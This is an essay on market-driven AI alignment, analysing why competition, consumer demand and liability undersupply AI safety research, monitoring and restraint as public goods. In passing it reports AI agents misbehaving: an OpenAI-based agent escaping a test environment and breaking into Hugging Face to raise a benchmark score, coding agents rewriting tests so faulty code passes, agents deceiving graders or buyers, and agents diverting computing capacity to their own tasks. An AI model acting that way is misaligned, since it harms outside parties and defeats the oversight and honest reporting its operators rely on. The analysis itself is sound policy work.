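# Underprovision of Safety as a Public Good in Market-Driven AI Alignment

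## Market-driven alignment and safety as a public good

Market-driven alignment is an approach to artificial intelligence in which the choices, contracts and competition of many private parties determine how AI systems behave. Its supporters offer it as an alternative to having one authority or company set a single objective for every system. The main economic objection, an old one, is that if a disaster would spread its cost over millions of people and firms, each has reason to pay for only a small part of the work that would prevent it, and their combined spending may be far too low. Economists call this underprovision, meaning that supply falls below the level at which one more dollar spent on safety would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by exactly one dollar.

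### One objective or many parties

An AI system is aligned when it uses its abilities as people intend, or in keeping with their values or norms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that "alignment" can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these do not always agree.

A centrally specified reward is one objective, set by a single authority or developer, that AI systems learn to pursue in training. The developer turns the objective into a score. The model produces an answer, people or a program score it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. But a score usually captures only part of what the developer wants. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer may train a model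 to predict the next word of a text when the real aim is a product that gives accurate and helpful information.

Under market-driven alignment, no one has to get the whole objective right at the start. Each developer trains its models on a reward it chooses. Market influence comes afterwards, when other parties decide whether to buy, invest, insure or leave. A stakeholder is any private party whose choices shape AI behaviour or who bears its effects, such as a user, a deployer (a firm that uses a model in its own business), a developer, an investor or an insurer.

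Market-driven alignment differs less from training with a grader than it might seem, because a payment is also a reward. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that markets can correct the behaviour of AI agents quickly as society's needs change. It also warns that an agent may use deception to collect a clearly stated reward without doing the work. Replacing one grader with a million customers does not remove that problem, though a trick then has to fool more people.

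### Krier's three layers

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most concrete picture of how such a system might fit together. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He uses three nested layers to answer the question of whom an AI agent should be loyal to.

The law is the outermost layer. The state forbids an agent to help with fraud, a contract killing or the purchase of materials for a bioweapon, however its owner has customised it. Competing providers form the middle layer. A company that sells an agent may set its own terms and have the agent refuse topics that would hurt the company's brand. A customer who finds this too restrictive can go to a competitor. The individual user is at the centre, and tunes the agent to personal preferences until it serves as a tireless advocate. Krier expects competition in the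 middle layer to be the main thing that keeps agents loyal, since users who can switch with almost no effort or expense will soon drop an agent that works against them.

Three considerations favour this arrangement. The first, which Krier takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that a central planner cannot possess the facts that people hold about their own circumstances. One person tolerates loud music on a Saturday and hates it on a Sunday; another has a child with asthma and would pay to keep diesel trucks off the street. Nobody could write all of this into one objective. In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that getting models to follow what people intend has proved easier than it looked a decade ago, and that deciding whose values to follow may be the harder part. If so, an arrangement that lets people give different answers is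 attractive.

Then there is trial and error. Millions of pairings of user and agent amount, in Krier's phrase, to a "massive parallel experiment", in which bad designs lose customers and good ones spread. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) puts a related idea into mathematics. A user, Alice, deals with several AI providers, and none of them wants exactly what Alice wants. Write u for Alice's payoff and U₁ to Uₖ for the providers' payoffs. The providers satisfy "approximate market alignment" if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and summing to one, and a constant c, such that

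|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every circumstance, where ε is a small error. Suppose one provider wants what Alice wants plus a bonus b whenever Alice buys a certain drug, and a second provider wants what Alice wants minus the same b. With weights of one half each, the biases cancel and the error is zero. This is the assumption on which the results rest, so it has to hold in a real market before they apply there. The target is also Alice's payoff alone. A loss to strangers enters the formula only as far as Alice minds it.

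The remaining consideration is robustness. If everything depends on one system, an error in its objective affects everything, whereas a bad agent among millions does limited damage. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), Krier and four co-authors argue that general intelligence may first appear in groups of less capable agents with complementary skills, and that safeguards should account for this possibility. But a market with many sellers can still rest on very few models. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can reach all of them, and that even separately built models may share weaknesses. The argument from robustness therefore requires variety in the underlying models, which having many sellers does not guarantee.

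### Public goods, free riding and externalities

Two properties that economists use to classify goods help explain who pays for safety: whether one party's use leaves less for others, and whether the supplier can exclude those who do not pay.

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that people can use even if they don't pay for it. A published method for detecting that a model is hiding its intentions is an example. Many laboratories can use the method without making it less useful to each other, and once it is published, nobody can restrict it to those who funded it.

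Like a public good, a club good can serve many users at once, but its owner can exclude people. One example is a suite of safety tests open only to paying members. The fees can cover its cost, but the restriction keeps out developers who could be admitted at almost no extra cost. A private good benefits the party that buys it. When a bank pays to stop its customer-service chatbot from insulting people, the bank avoids embarrassment, but a rival's chatbot does not improve. All three purchases might appear in a budget under "AI safety", but only the published method raises the full public-good problem.

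Free riding means benefiting from something others pay for without contributing to it. A developer free rides if it uses a competitor's published safety method and spends the savings on making its own models more capable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that the temptation to free ride can block a safety measure even when every stakeholder agrees it would be worth having.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment while pursuing a high score on a cybersecurity benchmark, and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was harmed by a test whose result OpenAI wanted. Such harm can occur without anyone intending it. Alan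 Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had cheated to do what its makers asked.

### Who pays for research, monitoring and restraint

The objection to market-driven alignment applies to three kinds of safety in particular.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. The laboratory or grant-maker that funds a project pays the full cost upfront, before anyone knows whether it will work. If it works, every developer can use the result and everyone whom AI might harm is a little safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes from these large spillovers and fixed upfront costs that markets probably undersupply exploratory safety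 research, and notes that the same reasoning is the usual case for public research grants. This conclusion is inferred from the general economics of research, not from a measured shortfall. There are exceptions, since the Singapore document points to some findings that developers would share widely out of self-interest.

Monitoring means checking what deployed AI agents do, including whether their work is what it appears to be. The firm that runs the agents spends staff time and computing power on monitoring, and it gets part of the benefit because it learns whether its agents are doing their jobs. The rest of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the owners of systems that a misbehaving agent might break into. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models this split with agents that divert a firm's computing capacity to their own tasks, which raises the risk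 of a loss that everyone shares.

The imbalance is clearest in the case of restraint, which means delaying or forgoing a profitable training run, release or use because of its risk to others. The firm that holds back gives up the revenue and, as Bengio and colleagues note, may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Everyone, including the competitor, benefits from the lower risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

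Anthropic's own safety policy shows this pressure. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July attributes the change to "a collective action problem" and separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe, a concern that goes beyond lost revenue. A company has an interest in finding such an argument persuasive,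 but the argument may still be right. If it is, one firm's restraint is worth much less to the public than restraint by all firms together.

### How well the label fits

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest discussion of whether "public good" is the right term for AI safety. It is a joint paper of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the research group Concordia AI. A global public good is one whose benefits reach the whole world, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. The paper is conceptual and sorts the parts of AI safety by their properties, but it does not estimate how underprovided each part is.

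The term "public good" fits safety knowledge best. A new technique for understanding how models work internally, or for making them robust, tends to influence practice across the field, even if patents or secrecy delay its spread. The term also fits the end result, a world in which AI systems do not cause disasters, because no one can limit that benefit to paying customers.

Safety may be a public good even though most of its inputs are private goods. Computing power, research funds and specialists' time are scarce, and whoever controls them can withhold them. For example, an engineer who spends the year on one company's safety team is not working for anyone else.

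A second difficulty is that much safety work also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues find that some of it can be separated from capability gains, including test protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising advanced systems are harder to separate. A company or government may withhold such work because a rival would gain from it, and the work is then no longer available to everyone. The overlap can also encourage safety research, since a developer has a commercial reason to pay for research that also improves its product.

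Calling safety a public good also raises political concerns. A handful of companies and states build the most advanced systems, and calling safety everybody's responsibility may let them off too lightly. Companies may also invest less in safety advances if they expect to have to give them away.

The paper's distinction between ways that contributions combine is perhaps its most useful part for the economics. For some goods, a single success is enough. Once one team has found a method of formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified), everyone can use it. For others, the weakest contributor decides the outcome, as when a disease spreads from the one country that does not monitor for it. A third group depends on the total of everyone's efforts. Much research resembles the first kind. Monitoring and restraint seem closer to the second, at least if Anthropic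 is right about who would set the pace, so an extra dollar spent on them by a firm that is already careful may achieve little.

### The objection in four premises

Stated as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. The benefits are shared. Work that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe protects everyone whom the catastrophe would hurt.
2. Nobody can exclude non-payers. A firm or person who contributed nothing enjoys the same protection as those who did.
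3. Each party bears only a small part of the loss. A user, a deployer or even a large developer would suffer a small fraction of the total damage.
4. No one can compel payment. Contributions are voluntary, and a party that declines to contribute faces no penalty.

Each party therefore weighs the full cost of a dollar spent on safety against its own small share of the benefit, and spends far less than would be worthwhile for all of them together.

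The premise about compulsion applies to Krier's two inner layers, the providers and the users. The outer layer contains a state that can tax and forbid, which Krier makes responsible for preventing man-made pandemics and other catastrophes that no one could price. Krier also hopes that AI agents will one day reduce transaction costs enough for groups of people to fund public goods among themselves. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), another defence of markets, divides the labour more traditionally. It expects markets to keep gathering information and encouraging innovation in the far future, and leaves public goods to democratic institutions. The objection therefore applies to safety that the law does not already require, which includes most of the research, monitoring and restraint that a company could undertake.

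## The safety that buyers pay for

Defenders of markets reply to the free-rider objection that no customer wants an agent that games its task. A software company that uses a coding agent wants working code. If the agent rewrites the tests so that faulty code passes them, the company loses money when the program breaks, and it may switch to another developer. The developer that fixes this behavior keeps the customer. On this view, much alignment work is ordinary quality control, and developers don't need public spirit to do it.

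The reply holds for many failures. Its scope depends on who loses money when an AI system misbehaves, and on whether that party can give the developer enough incentive to prevent the loss.

### A supply chain of chatbots

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one company that provides a language model to several competing firms, which build it into their products. The firms might be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a traveller asks about cancelling a booking and the chatbot gives legal advice it is not qualified to give, the agency's reputation suffers. In the paper's basic model, only the agencies lose money from such accidents.

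Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices settle where customers will buy that amount.

Everyone maximises profit at each step, knowing what has already happened and foreseeing what will follow.

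Tsoy measures safety work by the number of training examples collected. If the provider collects n examples and an agency adds k of its own, each unit the agency sells costs it

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost per unit with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents before any additional safety training (n starts at 1, to allow for the model's initial safety). The exponent β determines how quickly accidents fall as examples accumulate. Its use follows research on scaling laws, which describe how the errors of neural networks shrink smoothly as training data grows. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit an agency's business less well than the agency's own. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples do as much good as 100 of the agency's. If β is 1, doubling the combined total halves the cost of accidents.

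The access fee gives the provider a reason to make its model safer, even though accidents cost it nothing. A safer model is worth more to an agency, and the two sides split the gain according to their bargaining power. Suppose extra safety training would be worth $100,000 to each of four agencies, and the provider can capture half of any gain. It can then raise its fees by $200,000 in total.

The provider will do the training if it costs $150,000 but not if it costs $300,000, even though the agencies would gain $400,000. Together the agencies would be willing to cover the cost, but each bargains separately, and only after the provider has spent its money, so the provider may invest too little. Tsoy's formulas imply that under a flat subscription fee, with the provider's share and ρ both at one half, the provider collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's profit,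 as long as the agencies also do some training of their own. So a collective action problem can arise even when every party that stands to lose is a paying customer.

Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from the others. Because the agency counts those captured sales as a gain even though they add nothing to the industry's total, the agencies pay for more safety than they would if they jointly maximised profit. For four agencies whose services are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), with β equal to 1, the formulas give each agency a target for effective training examples 41 percent above the joint-profit level. That target is about 6 percent below the best level for the firms and their customers together, on a measure that excludes any direct harm accidents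 do to customers. If the services are close enough substitutes, the agencies exceed that level too.

More competitors don't necessarily bring more safety. Each additional agency in the model reduces the others' sales and profits, which reduces how much each finds it worthwhile to spend.

The provider's shortfall may also matter less to travellers than it seems. An agency that does its own safety training makes up the shortfall until it reaches its own target. This is wasteful because four agencies pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. Travellers get a less safe chatbot only if the agencies rely on the provider for all safety training.

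Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. In it, switching between providers must be somewhat difficult, because otherwise they would undercut one another until none earned anything from its customers. This is in tension with Krier's hope that nearly effortless switching will keep AI agents loyal. A provider that customers can drop at once has a strong reason to please them, but it may earn little profit to cover the cost of safety training.

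### What a minimum standard does

A regulator in Tsoy's model can set a minimum level of safety for the finished chatbots. A minimum below the level the agencies already reach changes nothing. If it is higher, they train up to it, and the provider does at least as much as before. The regulator can instead set a minimum for the provider's own model. The agencies may then cut back their own training, but never by enough to lower the total. While the agencies are doing some training, a moderate standard for the provider raises the industry's profit, because the provider then does work that they all wanted but could not arrange to buy.

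This result is more favourable than the one Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari reached in an earlier model with one provider and one firm, where weak regulation could reduce safety. But in Tsoy's model, a strict standard reduces profits and may lead the agencies to give up the AI system or the provider to leave the market. The analysis also assumes perfect enforcement, with reliable audits and fines large enough to deter cheating.

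If the law only moves part of an existing liability for accidents from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and the level of safety does not change. Only a new liability, for losses that neither had to pay for before, can change how much they invest in safety.

Tsoy's model covers only "lower-impact errors" and excludes catastrophic risk. It would be hard to extend to a disaster that bankrupts the firm, because a scaling curve describes mistakes that happen often enough to be counted, and the calculations assume that accidents cost little compared with what a firm earns on its sales.

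### Competition for one user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* deals with biased advice and gives competition a still larger role. Its condition of approximate market alignment is that the payoff of the user, Alice, lies within a small error, ε, of the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the providers' payoffs.

To put numbers on the earlier example of two opposite biases, suppose Alice is a doctor choosing between drugs X and Y. Half her patients do better on X and half on Y, and only the AI models can identify the better drug for each patient. Whenever she prescribes X, provider 1 gains an extra 0.2 and provider 2 loses 0.2.

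| Patient and prescription | Alice | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Average of the two providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to X, gets X | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Suited to X, gets Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Suited to Y, gets X | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Suited to Y, gets Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Provider 1 wants every patient to get X and provider 2 wants every patient to get Y, so neither wants to give good advice. But the average of their payoffs equals Alice's in every row, so ε is zero.

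Now suppose both models recommend X for everyone and Alice follows that advice. Her average payoff is 0.55, and provider 2 gets only 0.35. If provider 2 offers honest advice, Alice prefers its model. Her payoff rises to 0.6 and provider 2's to 0.5, while provider 1's falls from 0.75 to 0.70. Provider 1 cannot win her back, because nothing it could offer is better for her than honest advice. The general proof works the same way. Since Alice's payoff is an average of the providers' payoffs, any arrangement that leaves her worse off than honest advice also leaves at least one provider worse off, and that provider has a reason to offer honest advice.

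The main theorem guarantees that Alice's expected payoff is at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own model. If she tries out the models and picks one, the result needs no other condition on the information she and the models hold. If she consults all of them before each decision, the simplest proof also requires that a perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action. Another version allows for a user who sometimes chooses badly, but adds error terms to the bound.

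The researchers tested whether such averages exist, using 100 rewordings of one instruction to a language model as stand-ins for 100 imperfectly aligned systems. On 1,000 moral scenarios, with a language model given the original instruction serving as the user, the best weighted combination had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version. On film ratings from people, the reduction was up to 75 percent. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. This matters less for the theorem, which requires only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them. In a third test, which used opinion polls, combinations of nine models matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

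They also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six providers. Alice never did worse than the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second provider significantly improved her outcome. These are toy markets. Equilibria of this kind are hard to compute even in simple settings, and Alice has to draw the right conclusions from all of the models' outputs.

Suppose instead that drug X is an antibiotic, and that each prescription breeds resistant bacteria that lower other people's payoffs by 0.3 in total. For a patient suited to X, Alice's payoffs are still 0.6 from X and 0.5 from Y, so she wants X. Once the losses to others are counted, X is worth only 0.3, less than Y. But the condition depends on Alice's payoffs, so it still holds exactly, and competition leads the models to recommend X. Alice would choose Y only if she gave other people's losses more than a third of their full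 weight.

Adding a conscientious third provider that refuses to recommend X because of the resistance doesn't help much. The condition allows it a weight of zero, so the other two still average to Alice's payoff, and Alice still gets the result she wants under the theorem. If all three refused, their payoffs would no longer average to hers, and their caution would count as misalignment. The paper proposes extending the model to many users with different wishes, which would add customers but not people who are affected by AI without using it.

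### What customers have paid for

Few studies measure how much people will pay for safer AI, and the most detailed measurements concern privacy. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans or neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. The choices imply that users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount for avoiding human review was $15.24.

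Respondents did not have to pay these amounts, and their behaviour suggests treating the figures with caution. More than 80 percent of users in the same survey were concerned about how companies use their data, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. One reason may be that many didn't know they lacked protection, since about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

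*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found stronger demand in an experiment where participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the protection's theoretical value, but few real certificates could offer an absolute guarantee. Trust may also do more to attract paying customers than to increase how much they will pay. In the survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people with greater trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI agent (odds ratio 1.52), but among those willing to pay, trust had no clear relation to the amount.

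Every feature Zou priced protects or pleases the person who pays. Respondents could not choose, for example, a plan whose model was less likely to help someone else commit a crime.

The closest thing to a test of demand for other people's safety came in late February 2026. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of its model Claude. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some users called for a boycott over a contract that Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) puts at $200 million.

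Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites data from the app-data company Sensor Tower showing that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent in one day, on February 28. Downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on February 27 and another 51 percent on February 28, and its in-app subscription revenue rose 28 and 25 percent on those days. But ChatGPT still had a mobile audience 60 times as large as Claude's, and its daily users in the United States were only 2 percent below the previous week's level.

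Some of Claude's gains lasted. Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults three times in March and April 2026 and found that the share who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0 percent to 4.4 percent, then slipped to 4.3 percent. *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), published by The Next Web, cites card records from about 28 million American consumers that show roughly 75 percent more paying Claude customers in June than in January. Most ChatGPT subscribers kept their subscriptions. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, found that among people paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025, 80.4 percent still subscribed to ChatGPT six months later, compared with 72.5 percent of those who had been paying for both.

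It is hard to say how much of this the dispute caused. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also credits new products and viral marketing. 9to5Mac reports that Claude had already entered the top ten of the American App Store on February 13, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign. That earlier rise had apparently faded, since Lee reports that Claude climbed more than 20 places between February 22 and reaching number one. So the dispute probably brought in customers, at least for a while.

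The switching does not show how much these users would pay for safety. Changing chatbots takes little effort, and Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing users' saved information from elsewhere. People who switched may have cared about military uses of AI, disliked the government or been curious after seeing the news. None of these motives required paying more for a safer product. The Pentagon, the one large buyer involved, wanted fewer safeguards and dropped the supplier that insisted on them. A single procurement decision proves little about other buyers, but it shows that customer pressure can work against safety.

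The limited evidence gives some support to the idea that people will pay to protect themselves, but it shows very little about what they would pay to protect strangers.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

The same division appears in Tsoy's cost formula. The term b includes only the firm's own losses, from reputational damage or penalties. Suppose an accident costs the firm $1 and outsiders $99. With β equal to 1 and everything else unchanged, the firm aims for a tenth of the safety training it would want if it bore the full $100. If outsiders bear the whole loss and no fine follows, b is zero and the firm has no reason to do any safety training.

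Fines and customers leaving in protest can both shift a loss from outsiders to the firm. Even then, more safety training does not always reduce total harm. Tsoy points out that training lowers a firm's costs and so increases its sales. If each sale also does some harm that training cannot remove, the extra sales may do more damage than the training prevents.

Whether a failure hurts the buyer depends on the circumstances as much as on the kind of failure. A coding agent that fakes its test results cheats the buyer. But the buyer may be quite satisfied with an agent that gets the right result by breaking into another company's server, much as OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a benchmark score. Training that a developer pays for to stop the first kind of cheating may also reduce the second. Outsiders then get some protection for free, but how much depends on the buyer's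 losses. The buyer must also be able to notice the failure, which is a separate difficulty for monitoring, because a developer loses no sales when its agent fools the buyer completely.

Markets supply safety when a lack of it hurts the buyer and the buyer can tell. That includes a large share of everyday reliability and some privacy, but not protection against catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer.

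## Why many small stakeholders pay too little to prevent a catastrophe

A catastrophe that hurt strangers on a large scale would also hurt the people who build, buy and finance AI systems, so each of them has a selfish reason to pay for some prevention. The free-rider objection therefore holds only if the total they would spend for selfish reasons is still too little.

### A model of voluntary contributions

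Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world L dollars. If nobody spends anything on safety, its probability is p₀. If all stakeholders together spend G, the probability falls to

p₀·exp(−G/k)

where exp is the exponential function and k is a sum of money that measures how expensive safety is. Every additional k dollars removes about 63 percent of whatever risk remains, so early spending achieves more than later spending. The cost to everyone together is the expected loss plus the spending:

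p₀·L·exp(−G/k) + G

One more dollar reduces the expected loss by (p₀·L/k)·exp(−G/k), and it is worth spending as long as this exceeds one dollar. Setting the expression equal to one and solving for G gives the joint optimum,

G* = k·ln(p₀·L/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Now let stakeholder i, who would bear a share sᵢ of the loss, decide alone. A dollar of safety still costs a dollar, but the stakeholder gets back only the fraction sᵢ of what it saves. So stakeholder i wants total spending to reach

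Gᵢ = k·ln(sᵢ·p₀·L/k)

and no more. When the formula gives a negative number, stakeholder i pays nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

The two amounts differ by k·ln(1/sᵢ). A bigger catastrophe raises both by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. The risk that remains when stakeholder i stops paying is 1/sᵢ times the risk at the joint optimum.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent, the loss is $10 trillion and k is $2 billion. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates. If nobody acts, the expected loss is $100 billion. The first dollar spent on safety reduces the expected loss by $50, and each $1.4 billion spent halves the remaining risk.

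| Who decides | Total safety spending | Remaining probability | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone jointly | $7.8 billion | 0.02% | $2 billion |
| One holder of a 20% share | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| Ten equal stakeholders, each acting alone | $3.2 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| One stakeholder that can lose at most $400 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.5% | $50 billion |
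| Fifty or more equal stakeholders, each acting alone | nothing | 1% | $100 billion |

Together, the ten equal stakeholders spend no more than any one of them would spend alone. If they split this spending evenly, each pays about $320 million. All ten would gain from raising their spending to the joint optimum, since each would pay a further $460 million and save $1.8 billion. But a stakeholder that paid the extra $460 million while the other nine added nothing would save itself only about $410 million, so none of them pays it.

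With fifty equal stakeholders, each gets back exactly one dollar from the first dollar it spends. With more than fifty, each gets back less than a dollar, so none of them spends anything. The cutoff number of stakeholders is p₀·L/k. A loss ten times as large would raise it to 500, still far fewer than the number of people who use AI.

### Why prices do not reveal what safety is worth

The joint optimum follows a rule that the economist Paul Samuelson formalised in 1954 in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, explains that efficient supply of a public good requires the sum of individual marginal rates of substitution to equal the marginal cost. A person's marginal rate of substitution is the amount of other goods they would give up for a little more of the public good. When the ten stakeholders have reached $7.8 billion,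 each would give ten cents for another dollar's worth of safety, so together they would give the dollar it costs.

In a market for bread, people buy different amounts at the same price. With a public good, everyone gets the same amount, so the prices would have to differ, with each person paying according to how much the good is worth to them. Someone would have to find out how much each person values it, and people who expect to pay according to their answers have a reason to understate that value. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Samuelson concluded that no decentralised system of prices could determine the best level of such goods.

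This conclusion weakens one of the better arguments for market-driven alignment. Krier values markets because they reveal what people know about their own circumstances. A customer who wants a more cautious chatbot reveals this by paying for one, but a customer who wants less risk of a global disaster has nothing to gain by revealing it and may gain by keeping quiet. Samuelson's claim is about prices, though, and doesn't rule out taxes, laws or cleverer funding rules as solutions.

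### Large stakeholders and the others

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the larger a group is, the smaller the share of the benefit each member receives, and the further the group falls short of what would be best for it. A small group can do fairly well without any organisation if one member has so much at stake that it would gain even if it paid the whole cost itself. Olson called such a group "privileged".

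Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's term to states. A great power might establish and enforce AI safety standards for its own benefit, which would also make other countries safer. They add that great powers acting separately may compete in ways that undo some of these gains.

Suppose, in the example, that one party would bear 20 percent of the loss and eighty others 1 percent each. The large party spends $4.6 billion and the eighty spend nothing. Varian proves more generally, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, that when only the total effort matters, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the rest free ride.

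That party may not be the one that can do the work at the lowest cost. Suppose an AI developer would bear 5 percent of the loss and a large outside party would bear 20 percent. Monitoring the developer's agents costs the outsider twice as much because it has no access to the developer's records. The outsider's ratio of loss share to cost is still twice the developer's, so it pays $6.4 billion for monitoring that the developer could have done for $3.2 billion.

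The case of fifty or more tiny stakeholders probably overstates the free-rider problem, because a few large actors would bear much of the loss from an AI catastrophe. A government whose citizens stood to bear a quarter of the loss would want about $5.1 billion spent on safety for their sake alone, which is 65 percent of the joint optimum. The remaining risk would be four times the ideal level, compared with ten times for the ten equal stakeholders.

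But a government can act on behalf of all its citizens, and private parties seldom have a stake of that size. The objection is therefore a better argument for relying on states than on markets.

Large investment funds also have too little reason to pay for safety, even though they own a slice of almost every listed company and would suffer wherever the damage fell. If half of the $10 trillion loss fell on listed companies and one fund manager held 8 percent of all of them, the portfolio would lose $400 billion, enough to justify $1.4 billion of safety spending. But the money belongs to millions of clients, and the manager's own interest is its future fees. If those are worth 1 percent of the portfolio, the manager stands to lose $4 billion, and its first dollar of safety spending returns two cents. Pinter reaches a similar conclusion about asset prices. Investors in AI capacity take account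 of their exposure to a common loss, but each treats the probability of that loss as given, so the danger can lower share prices without giving any shareholder a reason to reduce it.

### Losses larger than a company's assets

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the damage it causes, so losses beyond its assets do not deter it. In the example, a company with a 20 percent share would have a $2 trillion share of the loss. If it has only $400 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, and its spending on prevention falls from $4.6 billion to $1.4 billion. It would not spend more to prevent a worse disaster. If the total loss were $100 trillion, the joint optimum would rise to $12.4 billion, but the company would still spend only $1.4 billion.

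Legal liability alone cannot fix this. Varian shows that when only total effort matters, the right fine equals everyone else's losses and is charged to the party that can prevent the failure most cheaply. Here that fine would be trillions of dollars, but a court could collect only what the company has.

Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Suppose the whole $400 billion a company has at risk is liability, and there is a 50% chance that anyone could trace the disaster to the company. Its expected loss then halves, and its safety spending drops from $1.4 billion to zero.

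*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case of an existential disaster, where liability is useless because nobody would be alive to pay. It proposes that developers deposit capital before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm follows. Another approach, joint liability, holds several companies responsible for damage that any one of them causes.

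Bankruptcy limits a company's losses, but a catastrophe could kill the people who run it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who normally defends markets, argues that a worker who quits an AI company over safety concerns will simply be replaced. A reader replied that a chief executive has far more control. This raises the question of why an executive who wants to live, and who thinks superintelligence is near and dangerous, would keep putting the firm's resources into it.

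Fear of death makes executives somewhat cautious, but an executive who accepts a 1 percent risk of dying counts only one life, while the same risk to eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This would matter less if the rewards were spread as evenly as the danger, since a gamble that suited the executive might then suit most other people too. Some of the rewards, such as new medicines, would be widely shared, but the profits and power would not. An executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may also count only the risk that their own project adds.

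Some executives may think the danger is small. If so, they disagree with their critics about facts, and solving the free-rider problem would not settle that disagreement.

### Moving money between contributors

Shifting money to the parties who care more about safety often does not raise total spending on it. In 1986 Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, generalising earlier work by Peter Warr, showed that redistributing income among people who all contribute to a public good leaves the total contribution unchanged, provided that they all go on contributing. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) review the result in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*.

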